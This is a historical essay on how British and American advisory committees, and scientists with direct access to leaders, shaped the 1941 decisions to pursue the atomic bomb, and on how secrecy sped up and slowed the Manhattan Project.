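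The American cost is an approximation from Ord, who puts gaseous diffusion at 27% of the Manhattan Project's budget. The pound was worth about four dollars, so the report's cost estimate was too low by a factor of about 25, although the two plants differed in design. All four figures were wrong, and only the estimate of explosive power was conservative.

The MAUD report's estimates were still useful to ministers, who could not have judged whether a cross-section of 2 barns was a better value than 10 but could judge whether a weapon that might arrive in two and a half years was worth £5 million and some scarce engineers. To show what 1,800 tons of TNT would do, the report described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within about three-quarters of a mile. It also claimed that uranium would be cheaper than ordinary explosives for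 the energy released.

Ministers could commit the money in stages. The MAUD Committee said that planning for a factory had to start soon, but that really large spending could wait until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the plant. It named its sources for the practical estimates, which were Imperial Chemical Industries and an engineer from Metropolitan-Vickers for the date, and an expert at Woolwich, the government arsenal, for the gun that would fire two pieces of uranium together. It warned that any considerable delay in deciding would delay the weapon by the same amount.

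The report admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, so the committee tested the parts separately. The cross-section experiments reduced the doubt about the critical mass, and Simon's models reduced the doubt about the separation plant. The remaining risk was an unforeseen effect when engineers put everything together. A decision-maker therefore had to trust the committee more than Dowding had needed to trust Watson-Watt, who could show him an aircraft's echo on a screen.

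The low cost estimate probably made approval easier. If the report had estimated the plant's cost at £120 million, a government already paying for a war might have handed the project to the Americans at once or dropped it. Churchill approved the project before the official recommendations reached him, and in November the government set up an organisation under the cover name Tube Alloys to run it.

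### A letter and $6,000

The American government heard about uranium first. In July 1939 the Hungarian physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein, hoping he would urge Belgium to secure the uranium in its colony, the Congo. Alexander Sachs, an economist with friends in the White House, suggested writing to President Roosevelt instead. Einstein signed Szilard's draft on 2 August. Sachs did not deliver it until 11 October, after Germany had invaded Poland.

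The letter urged Roosevelt to obtain uranium and support research. It could alert him to a possibility but, unlike the memorandum written in Birmingham five months later, it contained no design or critical mass for a committee to check. Roosevelt responded by setting up the Uranium Committee, chaired by Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Its other members were two ordnance specialists, from the army and navy, and none of the three was a nuclear physicist.

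Szilard, Wigner, Edward Teller and others attended the first meeting, on 21 October, as guests. At Teller's request the members agreed to provide $6,000 for research on a chain reaction using graphite to slow the neutrons. Szilard estimated that the graphite alone would cost $33,000, and the $6,000 did not arrive until early the next year.

The committee reported to Roosevelt on 1 November. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, the committee mentioned both atomic power and a bomb, and asked for 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. Although it had mentioned a bomb, it funded work aimed at a slow-neutron reaction, which could run a reactor but not make a useful bomb.

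By May 1940 Enrico Fermi and Szilard had found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to look promising. In June the Uranium Committee gained a scientific subcommittee, which included Tuve and the chemist Harold Urey, and the navy soon agreed to spend $100,000 on isotope separation. Roosevelt also created the National Defense Research Committee that month under Vannevar Bush, an engineer and head of the Carnegie Institution of Washington. The new body absorbed the Uranium Committee, dropped its two military members and later allotted $40,000 to research on chain reactions.

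Smyth lists the three questions that guided American work from the summer of 1940: whether a chain reaction was possible under any circumstances, whether researchers could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether they could get pure enough materials. These were sensible questions for nuclear research in general, and the answers would eventually have helped to build a bomb. But the questions did not require anyone to estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, what it would destroy or when it could be ready.

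Some Americans knew about the idea of a fast-neutron uranium-235 bomb and were working on it before the MAUD report. In March 1941 Tuve's group supplied a measurement that, according to the Physics History Network, raised the Frisch–Peierls prediction only slightly. But this knowledge had not produced a recommendation that Bush could put before the president. Ord's claim that the American programme did not consider such a bomb for two years, until the British explained it, is therefore true of the programme's main direction but a little too sweeping.

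### The National Academy reports of May and July 1941

By March 1941 the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence was pressing for faster work, partly because British scientists, including Oliphant, had encouraged him. Bush told him to work through the existing committees, and in April asked the US National Academy of Sciences to review the programme. Arthur Compton chaired the review, joined by Lawrence and the physicists John Van Vleck and William Coolidge.

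The Academy's reviewers met Briggs's committee on 30 April, held a second meeting on 5 May and submitted their *Report of the Uranium Committee* on 17 May. Compton described its subject, in his covering letter to the Academy's president, as the possible military aspects of atomic fission. That was a very broad subject for a review that took less than three weeks from its first meeting. Bush thought the report neglected the practical difficulties.

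Bush had two industrial engineers, from Bell Laboratories and Westinghouse, join the review committee. It reported again on 11 July, and he was still disappointed. This was partly his own fault, since he had asked for a general review when he needed a judgement on one weapon. The engineers did not help much because nobody had given them a particular bomb or plant to assess.

### Briggs's safe and Oliphant's visit

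The MAUD findings reached the United States by several routes. On a mission to Washington in autumn 1940, Tizard and Cockcroft described the British work, and the two countries agreed to exchange information. The British then sent minutes and reports to Briggs. In July 1941, days after the second Academy report, Bush received a draft of the MAUD report from his organisation's liaison office in London, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*.

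The British heard little back. Oliphant flew to the United States in the late summer of 1941 and visited Briggs. He later recalled, in a passage Ptak quotes, that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man" had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant raised the matter with Lawrence, Fermi and James Conant, the president of Harvard and by then Bush's deputy on uranium.

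Conant had been arguing that the government should shelve the uranium project until after the war. In September, when presented with plans for a definite weapon, he changed his mind and said that "we must do it first", according to the Nuclear Museum (2014). He later credited the change to the conclusions of physicists in England and Lawrence's proposal to use plutonium.

The story of the safe explains less of the American delay than it seems to. Briggs's committee did lose months in which it could have redirected its experiments, but Bush had the draft report before Oliphant arrived. Ptak also goes too far in suggesting that Oliphant's visit led to the creation of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the larger agency that took charge of the programme, because Roosevelt had already ordered that in June. The account of Briggs relies heavily on the memory of Oliphant, who was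 angry. According to the Physics History Network, Richard Rhodes, who wrote the best-known history of the period, is sometimes too negative about the pace of early support for fission research because he views it in light of what happened later.

Oliphant's visit mattered chiefly because it brought the British results to physicists who could argue for them. Lawrence already wanted a larger programme, and he could now point to a specific bomb proposal with an estimated critical mass and a projected date. The Department of Energy attributes the MAUD report's influence to its plans for producing a bomb and to the respect Bush, Conant and Roosevelt had for its British authors.

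### The Academy's third report

Bush now changed both the committees and the question under review. He put Fermi in charge of theoretical work in the uranium section and Urey in charge of isotope separation. He also added the chemical engineer Warren Lewis and the chemists George Kistiakowsky and Robert Mulliken to the Academy review. This time he told Compton to address the critical mass and destructive power of a bomb, partly to check the British results. On 9 October he described those results to Roosevelt, who let him begin planning.

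Urey and another member of the uranium section went to England that month. James Chadwick told them that pure uranium-235 had a 99% chance of producing an explosive reaction. He was not a neutral judge of the report, since he had largely written it, but the visitors could question him about it.

In its report of 6 November, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) considered an explosive reaction in uranium-235, beginning with its chance of success and the destruction it would probably cause. The Academy warned that bombs using this reaction might dominate military action within a few years. It judged the prediction of an explosion about as certain as any untested prediction could be, and recommended expanding isotope separation immediately.

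The Academy put the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms, a much wider range than the British one. The range was still narrow enough to decide whether to start, because even 100 kilograms would fit in an aircraft, though it would have been awkward for a minister choosing a factory. Fakley notes that the Academy was less optimistic than the MAUD Committee about the bomb's effect, the time needed and the cost. The Academy also omitted plutonium, although Lawrence, whose laboratory had discovered it, was a member.

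Compton's committee had copies of the MAUD reports, and Bush had asked it to verify them, so the American report was not an independent confirmation. Its wider range and higher costs suggest that the committee's members did their own calculations, but their agreement on the main point is still weaker evidence than it would be if they had never seen the British work.

### The question, members, experiments and deadline

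| | MAUD Committee | Uranium Committee to mid-1941 | Academy, May and July 1941 | Academy, November 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could Britain make a uranium bomb for this war? | Could a chain reaction work, and could anyone separate uranium-235? | What military uses might fission have? | Would a uranium-235 bomb work, and what would it destroy? |
| Members | Mostly physicists, several with their own laboratories | A laboratory director and two ordnance specialists, then physicists | Four physicists, then two engineers as well | Physicists, engineers and chemists |
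| Experiments | Cross-sections, separation models and chain reactions, brought together in one report | Graphite, chain reactions and separation at several institutions | Reviewed other people's results | Reviewed American and British results |
| Timetable | Material for a bomb by the end of 1943 | No target date for a weapon | First report within three weeks of its first meeting | Report about two months after Bush's request |

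By 1941 groups at Columbia, Princeton, Chicago, Virginia and elsewhere were studying fission or isotope separation. The Americans had at least as many laboratories at work as the British, so a shortage of research cannot explain the difference between London and Washington. The MAUD Committee directed its experiments at the numbers it needed for a particular bomb, while the Uranium Committee funded useful research without having to combine the results into a design.

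Committee membership mattered too, but changing it was not enough. Briggs's committee had good physicists from June 1940, and Lawrence sat on the Academy review that disappointed Bush in May 1941. Several of the same people produced a much more useful report that November, after Bush had asked a narrower question and they had British work to check. The question and the available evidence changed within a few weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each improved the report.

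The MAUD Committee seems to have had no deadline for reporting, and it took 15 months. But the hope of having a bomb during the war meant that it had to consider factories and engineers as well as physics. Compton's first review was much faster and achieved less, so a short deadline does not by itself produce a report that a government can use.

### Whether the war explains the difference

Britain entered the war in September 1939 and the United States in December 1941. A government under attack has stronger reasons to try an expensive new weapon, and the MAUD report appealed to those reasons by promising decisive results "in the war". On this view, the Americans were slower because they had less to fear, and the design of their committees hardly mattered.

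The dates don't fit this explanation well. War at first slowed British work on fission because, as Fakley records, the government moved resources to more promising defence projects. For six months, Britain paid little attention to a uranium bomb. This changed after the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and the MAUD Committee first met a month before Germany attacked France.

Conant reversed his position, Roosevelt gave permission to begin planning and the Academy issued its third report while the United States was still at peace, before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The British assessment arrived between the second Academy report in July and the third in November. Neither the threat from Germany nor America's legal position changed enough in those months to explain the difference between the two reports.

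The United States was preparing for war while its committees reviewed the uranium evidence. Roosevelt set up Bush's research committee five days after France signed its armistice with Germany, and without that committee Bush would have had no authority to commission the reviews. Fear of a German bomb had also prompted Einstein's letter and the Birmingham memorandum. If Europe had been at peace, the MAUD report would have lacked its best argument for haste, and neither government would have had much reason to pay for a separation plant.

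In other countries, too, war did not always speed the work. Germany started a secret nuclear project in its war office in 1939, but the evidence Ord reviews suggests its scientists never considered a fast-neutron bomb. The Soviet Union had an official programme from the same year but gave it much lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941. Soviet scientists had worked out that a bomb needed fast neutrons, but their programme did not regain even moderate political support until 1943.

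## Scientists with direct access to heads of government

In 1941 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt both acted on the uranium evidence before their official reviews had finished. Each had heard the case from a scientist who had direct access to him and did not have to go through government departments.

Direct access can speed a decision in three ways. The scientist's assessment does not have to go through one department after another for comment. Someone the leader already trusts explains the technical findings in terms the leader can judge. And the leader may decide before formal advice arrives, so officials advise on how to carry out the decision instead of whether to make it. Each shortcut also removes a chance to catch a mistake.

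### Cherwell's minute to Churchill

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, met Churchill in 1921 and was his chief scientific adviser throughout the war. He became Lord Cherwell in 1941. Ruane (2022), a historian of Churchill and the bomb, says Lindemann wrote Churchill more than 2,000 minutes between 1940 and 1945, and that "Prof 10 lines please" was a regular request. According to a catalogue of Lindemann's papers by the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), his staff assembled the figures and he passed them to Churchill in a personal minute, often with a recommendation or a draft for Churchill to sign. A minister could therefore receive an order from the prime minister that Lindemann had written.

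Churchill needed less explanation of uranium than most politicians would have. In 1924 he and Lindemann had worked on a magazine article that imagined a bomb the size of an orange with the force of a thousand tons of explosive. The biographer Graham Farmelo said in an Oxford lecture that Lindemann drafted the 1931 article in which Churchill wrote that nuclear energy lacked only "the match to set the bonfire alight".

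According to Fakley, the MAUD Committee's report of July 1941 was officially to reach Churchill through the Ministry of Aircraft Production, the government's Scientific Advisory Committee and the Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces. Supporters of the project lobbied unofficially without waiting for this process. On 27 August Cherwell sent Churchill a minute summarising the report. He feared a German bomb, according to Ruane, and argued that a country with the weapon "would be able to dictate terms to the world".

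Three days later Churchill wrote to the Chiefs of Staff. *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (Attlee and Churchill, 1945), released on the day of the Hiroshima bomb, quotes what he wrote. He said he was personally content with existing explosives, but "we must not stand in the path of improvement". He wanted action along the lines Cherwell proposed, named Sir John Anderson as the minister responsible, and asked what the chiefs thought. They recommended immediate action with the maximum priority. Their agreement is weak evidence that they judged the scheme independently, because Churchill had already told them his own view and chosen the minister.

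The scientific panel meant to check the MAUD report had not finished when Churchill wrote his minute. The National Archives dates the panel's papers on the MAUD report to 22 to 24 September, more than three weeks later. Its catalogue entry *Tube Alloys Project* records that Lord Hankey wrote about the panel's own report to Anderson, whom Churchill had already put in charge. Direct access therefore saved about a month, or a little more if the Chiefs of Staff would have needed time to consider the panel's findings.

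Churchill wrote in 1945 that he would not have "turned on the full power of the State" unless Cherwell had kept him well informed. This exaggerates what he approved in 1941. Fakley puts British spending on the project in 1943 at only about half a million pounds. In the summer of 1942, the government faced the much larger decision of whether to build production plants, and concluded that Britain could not spare the resources and that the plants should be built in America.

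The same access soon led Churchill into a serious mistake. On 11 October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to him suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. Cherwell wanted the bomb to be British, and Churchill turned the offer down. Ruane says that most other government scientists thought Cherwell too optimistic about Britain's chances of building it alone, but Churchill did not ask them. A year later Cherwell accepted that only a joint project was practicable, but by then the Americans no longer wanted an equal partner.

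In his August 1945 statement, Churchill said the two countries joined their efforts as a result of Roosevelt's letter. Ruane's version is more convincing, because Fakley also describes British reluctance to merge the projects and Churchill had good reason at the time to play down an old disagreement with an ally.

Churchill also kept the bomb project secret from colleagues who might have questioned his decisions. In a 1953 note for Churchill, partly reproduced in the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, Cherwell wrote that neither the Cabinet nor the Defence Committee seemed ever to have discussed it during the war. When Anderson suggested in March 1944 that the ministers in charge of the armed services should at least know about the project, Churchill wrote "I do not agree".

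### Bush's meeting with Roosevelt and Wallace

Vannevar Bush had an advantage over Cherwell because he ran the American government's new research agency and could carry out whatever the president approved. Churchill had to give the British project to someone other than Cherwell.

On 9 October 1941 Bush met Roosevelt and the vice president, Henry Wallace, who had known about the uranium research since July. Bush did not wait for Arthur Compton's committee to finish checking the British findings. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he summarised the British results, discussed the possible cost and duration of a bomb project, and emphasised how uncertain it all was.

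Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible, let him discuss construction needs with the army, and said he could find the money. But Bush was only to do the research and development needed to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and he had to come back to the president before starting production. Roosevelt also asked him to draft an approach to the British, and the letter went to Churchill two days later.

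Historians disagree about how much this meeting settled. Reed notes that Hewlett and Anderson, in their official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, place the fundamental decision to proceed on 9 October 1941. The Department of Energy says that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project" and describes a series of small commitments. Both accounts fit the evidence if the meeting authorised a programme to study a bomb and left the decision to build one for later. Roosevelt gave final approval on 28 December 1942, more than 14 months after the meeting.

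Direct access did not always bring a quick reply. Compton's committee reported on 6 November 1941, estimating that isotope separation on a sufficient scale would cost $50–100 million. Bush forwarded the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Roosevelt returned it nearly eight weeks later, on 19 January 1942, after the United States had entered the war. In a handwritten note, he wrote "OK" and advised Bush to keep the report in his own safe.

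Bush kept working during those eight weeks. At the October meeting Roosevelt had restricted discussion of policy to a handful of people, later known as the Top Policy Group, who included Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall. At a meeting on 16 December, which the director of the budget also attended, Wallace and Stimson approved Bush's plans. These included pilot plants and engineering work that he expected to cost four or five million dollars, according to Smyth. Two days later Ernest Lawrence received $400,000 for electromagnetic separation. In his March progress report, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, Bush (1942) said he had hurried the work in every way possible since the instructions of 9 October.

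One conversation with the president let Bush begin organising a much larger effort about four weeks before Compton's committee reported. Because Roosevelt had withheld permission for production, an unfavourable report from Compton could still have stopped the project before much money was spent.

### The letter to Deng Xiaoping

In March 1986, four Chinese scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. They proposed that China speed up its development of advanced technology to keep pace with other countries. China's Ministry of Science and Technology says in *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* that Deng personally approved the resulting programme. The 863 in its name refers to the year and month of the letter.

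Wikipedia's *863 Program* dates the letter to 3 March and says Deng approved the programme within two days. That would be the fastest response to a written proposal among these cases, but an encyclopaedia entry is weak evidence for such a short interval, and the ministry gives no interval. The ministry credits Deng's "strategic vision and resolution", but it has an obvious reason to stress the leader's decisiveness in an official history and pass over the work of officials.

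Even if the two-day figure is right, Deng can have approved only the general direction of a programme that went on to run through three successive five-year plans. Somebody still had to choose the fields of research, set a budget and decide which laboratories would do the work. A response time measured only to Deng's approval excludes these decisions.

It also leaves out what came before the letter. According to Wikipedia, the Chinese programme was inspired by the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" missile defence plan that President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* describes a meeting where scientists discussed Reagan's plan and the future of China's space industry. One of them, Ren Xinmin, warned that China would fall further behind unless it soon began planning its own manned space programme. Chinese scientists therefore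 spent the three years between Reagan's proposal and the letter working out what they wanted to ask for.

### The quarrel between Tizard and Lindemann

In *Science and Government*, a book from the early 1960s, C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a physicist, made the best-known case against relying on one scientist. He argued that a scientist who has a leader's trust can be wrong about something his colleagues understand better, and that friendship and secrecy then protect him from correction. His main example was Lindemann, whom he contrasted with Henry Tizard, who chaired the committee that backed radar.

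Lindemann and Tizard had been friends for years when Lindemann joined Tizard's committee. In Snow's account, quoted by the blog Chicago Boyz, Lindemann kept pressing for infrared detection and for aerial mines, explosive charges that would hang in the path of bombers, and he objected to nearly everything Tizard decided. "For twelve months Lindemann ground on with his feud," Snow wrote. Tizard went ahead with radar and let him register his disagreement, but the arguments gradually wore the other members down.

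Snow clearly took Tizard's side, and the dispute was less simple than a choice for or against radar. Ruane records that Lindemann supported the development of radar in the 1930s. Lindemann and Churchill also complained that the people in charge of air defence research were too slow. Churchill (1938), in *Churchill's frustration with the Air Defence Research Committee*, told Sir Kingsley Wood, the air minister, that he had never seen anything like the "slow-motion picture" of this related committee's work. He protested that experiments on new types of shells took place only at long intervals and on a petty scale.

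Farmelo says that Churchill and Lindemann thought Tizard and his colleagues were working too slowly and that Lindemann should be in charge. Their complaint may have been fair about shells, but it was unfair about radar. By June 1938, when Churchill wrote his letter, the government had ordered twenty more coastal stations and the RAF had been practising interceptions for nearly two years.

On the committee, Tizard could overrule Lindemann. This changed in May 1940, when Churchill became prime minister and brought Lindemann into Downing Street. Tizard complained that year that "the man with the wrong ideas" now had all Churchill's drive and enthusiasm behind him. Lindemann's judgement was presumably no worse than in 1936, but his mistakes could now do much more damage because no committee reviewed his advice before Churchill acted on it.

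### The bombing estimates

By the summer of 1941 Churchill was uneasy about Britain's bombing of Germany and asked Cherwell to look into it. Bernard Lovell, a radio astronomer who worked on radar during the war, recalls in an interview for Web of Stories that Cherwell had Butt, a member of his staff, investigate using aerial photographs. Butt found that only about one bomber in three was getting within five miles of its target. A circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so even the crews that got that close might have been bombing open fields.

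Ruane's slightly different version of the finding is that the raids of 1941–42 were less than a third as effective as the Air Ministry claimed. Either way, this was direct access at its most useful, because the ministry had an interest in believing its own reports, and someone outside it checked them and told the prime minister they were wrong.

Cherwell then pressed Churchill to back area bombing, which meant attacking whole industrial cities to cripple German production and morale. This went well beyond what the photographs could support. They showed that crews could not find small targets, which could justify aiming at larger ones but could equally justify bombing less and using the aircraft elsewhere. They did not show how much destroying a city would weaken the German war effort.

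In 1942 Cherwell gave Churchill an estimate of how much German housing the bombers could destroy. Tizard and Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had served on Tizard's radar committee, thought the estimate far too high, but the bombing went ahead. Snow used the episode as his second example of a trusted adviser getting his way over better-founded objections. Ruane agrees with Snow on the main point and judges that Cherwell badly miscalculated what area bombing could achieve in strictly military terms.

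Tizard and Blackett were at least as well qualified as Cherwell to check the figures, but neither had comparable influence with Churchill. Lord Moran, Churchill's doctor, could not imagine him listening to any other scientist. When a member of Parliament questioned Churchill's reliance on Cherwell in November 1941, Churchill muttered "Love me, love my dog", and shortly afterwards bellowed at the man in the smoking room (Mukerjee, 2011, *Lord Cherwell*). People who saw this had little reason to bring him criticism of Cherwell's arithmetic.

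Cherwell's access to Churchill explains only part of the bombing campaign against Germany. Downing's *Churchill and the scientists* describes Cherwell as the scientist who restarted it, but the RAF already had bombers, crews and commanders who wanted to use them, so Churchill would have heard arguments for bombing from other people too.

Lindemann's defenders judge him on his whole record. The physicist George Thomson admitted in an obituary that Lindemann had made mistakes, backed some failures and been tactless, but concluded that "on balance the good far outweighed the harm". Ruane considers this a model of objectivity, but Thomson had a stake in the judgement because he had chaired the MAUD Committee, whose report Lindemann took to Churchill.

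Lindemann's record is mixed. Ruane credits him with pushing for the proximity fuse, which sets off a shell when it comes near its target, and for bending the radio beams that guided German bombers at night. He faults Lindemann for opposing the early use of "Window", a method of confusing enemy radar, and for underestimating the V-2 rocket. The Centre for Scientific Archives finds it difficult to say how much difference Lindemann's statistical approach to military problems made, because other scientists were adopting similar methods at the time.

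Snow's complaint was about what happens when the adviser is wrong, so showing that advisers are usually right would not answer it. Even an adviser who is right four times out of five needs someone who can catch the error. Roosevelt's arrangement with Bush offered more protection against such errors, because Compton's committee continued its review after the October meeting and Bush needed further permission before the most expensive stage.

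### Did access cause the speed?

Alexander Sachs also had direct access to Roosevelt and brought him Einstein's letter in October 1939. The Uranium Committee first met ten days later, and Smyth describes its meetings as very informal.

| Who had access | What the leader heard | Time to first response | What the response provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachs to Roosevelt, October 1939 | A warning, without a design or a critical mass | 10 days | A small committee and $6,000 |
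| Cherwell to Churchill, August 1941 | A summary of the finished MAUD report | 3 days | A responsible minister and a programme of development |
| Bush to Roosevelt, October 1941 | The British findings, with a discussion of cost and duration | Same day | Research and cost studies, but no production |
| Four scientists to Deng, March 1986 | A proposal for research in advanced technology | 2 days, according to Wikipedia | Approval of a national programme |

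All four leaders responded within ten days, even to Sachs, who had the weakest case. Access therefore seems to bring a quick answer, but what the leader commits depends much more on the proposal. Roosevelt offers the closest comparison because he heard about the same subject twice in two years, first from Sachs, who presented only a possibility, and then from Bush, who proposed a specific weapon.

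Other differences between the two cases might explain part of the larger response. Sachs was an economist with no laboratory or agency, while Bush could start work immediately, and by October 1941 the United States was much closer to war.

Britain provides a better test, because there the adviser and the leader stayed the same. Cherwell had direct access to Churchill from May 1940, but the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons* says that scientists struggled for a time to convince the government that a bomb was realistic. It calls Cherwell "an atomic convert" by August 1941. His access did little for the uranium project for more than a year, and led to a decision only after the MAUD Committee had given him something definite to recommend.

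Access also does little to help a scientist who asks for something the leader does not want. Niels Bohr, whose theoretical work had shown which uranium isotope was fissioning, had a chance to speak to both Churchill and Roosevelt later in the war. He feared that building the bomb without telling the Soviet Union would lead to an arms race. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, neither leader took his views seriously. Bohr knew far more physics than Sachs and had a greater reputation than Cherwell, but he was asking the two leaders to give up a secret they hoped would bring them an advantage.

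In 1941, scientists' direct access to heads of government mostly sped up decisions on a case that other people had already made. It saved about a month in London, where 17 months passed between the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and Churchill's minute, and about four weeks in Washington.

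## What secrecy speeds and what it slows

Churchill and Roosevelt could act on the uranium evidence within days partly because so few people knew there was a decision to make. But secrecy later separated scientists who needed each other's results, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from learning the main facts.

### Paying for a bomb without a debate

By December 1942 the US Army had taken $85 million for the bomb from construction money controlled by its Chief of Engineers. The whole programme looked likely to cost about $400 million. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Bush (1942) proposed that Roosevelt ask Congress for the other $315 million early in 1943. Bush wanted the Chief of Engineers to be free until then to sign contracts for more money than he had, and to pay the bills from any funds under his control.

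Bush warned Roosevelt that defending the request before a congressional appropriations committee, which approves government spending, would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (Wellerstein, 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). He also feared that no such committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. A sceptical committee would have had plenty to question. Between June and December 1942, the estimated amount of material needed for a useful bomb rose from 5–10 kilograms to 15–25, which made the plants larger and more expensive, and Bush admitted that nobody could yet estimate the total cost accurately.

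In 1944 officials finally told a few congressional leaders about the Manhattan Project. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes separate meetings for House and Senate leaders. Secretary of War Henry Stimson brought General George Marshall to impress the House leaders. One senator got a telephone call an hour before his meeting and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Officials asked the leaders to hide about $800 million in a military spending bill and to discourage questions. Congress approved the money under the heading "expediting production", and Edmondson found no sign in the floor debate records that anyone had asked about it.

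Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for, but many more knew that the army was building something very large. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the project employed 120,000 people and that members were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. He and Marshall had mentioned the project in closed sessions of a House subcommittee whenever they needed money, without saying what it was. The War Department had also refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee inspect the site in Washington state.

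By February 1945 Albert Engel, a Republican on the subcommittee, was no longer satisfied and said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson had a few days to respond before a House debate on the department's funds. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and suggested that a small group of trusted members visit the two main plants.

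The hidden funding spared the project a public hearing and any risk that Congress would vote it down. It is much less clear how many months this saved. The leaders who heard about the bomb in 1944 agreed to help, so a private briefing early in 1943 might have worked just as well. Secrecy also removed a check on costs, and by Wellerstein's reckoning the project cost about five times Bush's estimate.

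### Refugee physicists and the committees

Frisch and Peierls could not be members of the MAUD Committee because they were refugees from enemy countries, but the committee consulted them and later formed a technical subcommittee that they could join. Their exclusion probably caused little delay, because Frisch went on measuring cross-sections and the members who used his results could ask him about them.

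In the United States, Szilard, Wigner and Teller had been only guests of the Uranium Committee, which was set up because of Szilard's letter. When Bush took over the committee in June 1940, he barred foreign-born scientists from membership. They continued their experiments in university laboratories but had no formal say in what the programme should do. Bush began to relax the bar in 1941, when he put Fermi, an Italian, in charge of theoretical work. Both countries eventually dropped their objections so completely that Frisch and Peierls led groups at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb.

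Szilard thought that the restrictions on information had done more damage than the loss of committee seats. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, a long complaint drafted in February 1944, Szilard (1944) traced the trouble to the autumn of 1940, when officials stopped groups working on related problems from exchanging views freely, a practice known as compartmentalisation. At Columbia University, he and Fermi were studying fission while Harold Urey worked on separating isotopes. Szilard argued that because the two groups had too little contact, neither saw that separated uranium-235 would make a bomb light enough to use, even though he and Fermi had already made the relevant nuclear measurements. In Britain, a handful of physicists who could discuss both subjects saw it at once.

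The dates support only part of his argument. Frisch and Peierls did their calculation by March 1940, about half a year before the American restrictions began. Physicists at Columbia could still talk to each other then, but they missed the idea. Compartmentalisation may have stopped them from catching up during the following year, but it can't explain why they were already behind.

His examples from later in the project are more convincing. Physicists outside Ernest Lawrence's group could not get the information they needed to suggest improvements to electromagnetic separation, which was expensive and required a lot of skilled labour. Urey's group thought their process for making heavy water would use a third or a quarter as much coal as the one chosen by the chemical company DuPont. Officials refused to let them develop it with another firm, and scientists heard this defended as a way to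 protect secrecy by limiting the number of companies involved.

Szilard also described a "question-answer game" between DuPont's engineers and the scientists in Chicago. If the engineers asked only for a safe distance between reactors, the scientists made the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answered ten miles. He wrote that they would have given a very different answer if they had been free to weigh safety against the cost of roads and concrete. DuPont's decision to keep the design work to itself contributed to this at least as much as security rules did.

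Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that, for security reasons, people often left the importance of plutonium out of written records, and sometimes the bomb itself. A reviewer who relied on these records would have had trouble judging whether the work was heading in the right direction.

Szilard was an angry witness, and he did not blame secrecy for every delay. He counted four months lost because the army hired an unsuitable engineering firm, and five because a committee moved an experimental reactor to Tennessee for a reason that turned out to be wrong. Managers could have made the same mistakes in an open project. The gaseous diffusion plant and the large reactors both worked, though he had given them no better than an even chance.

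### The quarrel over information with Britain

American and British scientists exchanged results fairly freely until the middle of 1942. That August, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, proposed closer cooperation, but by then the US Army had taken over the American work. Fakley suggests that the Americans probably no longer thought the British had much to contribute. The army's security system soon limited the exchange to little more than results on gaseous diffusion and heavy water.

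In his report of December 1942, Bush considered three policies: stopping all exchange, sharing everything, or sharing only what the recipient could use at once. He recommended the third and proposed different rules for each part of the work.

| Subject | Exchange with Britain under Bush's plan |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | None, because Britain was not working on it |
| Gaseous diffusion | Unrestricted between those designing and building the plants |
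| Plutonium and heavy water | Scientific research, but no plant designs |
| Bomb design | None |

Bush reasoned that allies should share military secrets only to help win the current war. Britain had said it would not build production plants during the war, so giving it American plant designs would not help win it. He thought that even a complete break with Britain would slow the American programme only slightly. The main risk he saw was that Canada might respond by withholding heavy water and uranium ore.

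Secrecy was only one of the motives. The same report stressed the enormous commercial and political importance of atomic power after the war, and a country that kept its plant designs to itself would start with an advantage. The agreement that ended the dispute also let the United States limit Britain's commercial gains from the project, which suggests that the Americans were worried about commercial competition as well as German spies.

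Churchill complained to Roosevelt in early 1943, but for some months nothing changed. The British considered building a bomb alone and concluded that they could not do it in time to affect the war. The deadlock ended in July, when Bush and Stimson visited London and cleared up several misunderstandings with Churchill. Anderson then went to Washington to settle how the exchange would work.

On 19 August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. They promised that their countries would not use the bomb against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. The agreement also renewed the exchange of information and set up a joint policy committee. The British saw from the American figures that the estimated cost had already passed a billion dollars. James Chadwick decided that Britain should give up any wartime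 project of its own and send its scientists to help the Americans.

Eight months passed between Bush's recommendation and the agreement. Chadwick, Peierls and Oliphant moved to America before the end of 1943, and most of the other British scientists followed in 1944, so Britain lost about a year of useful participation.

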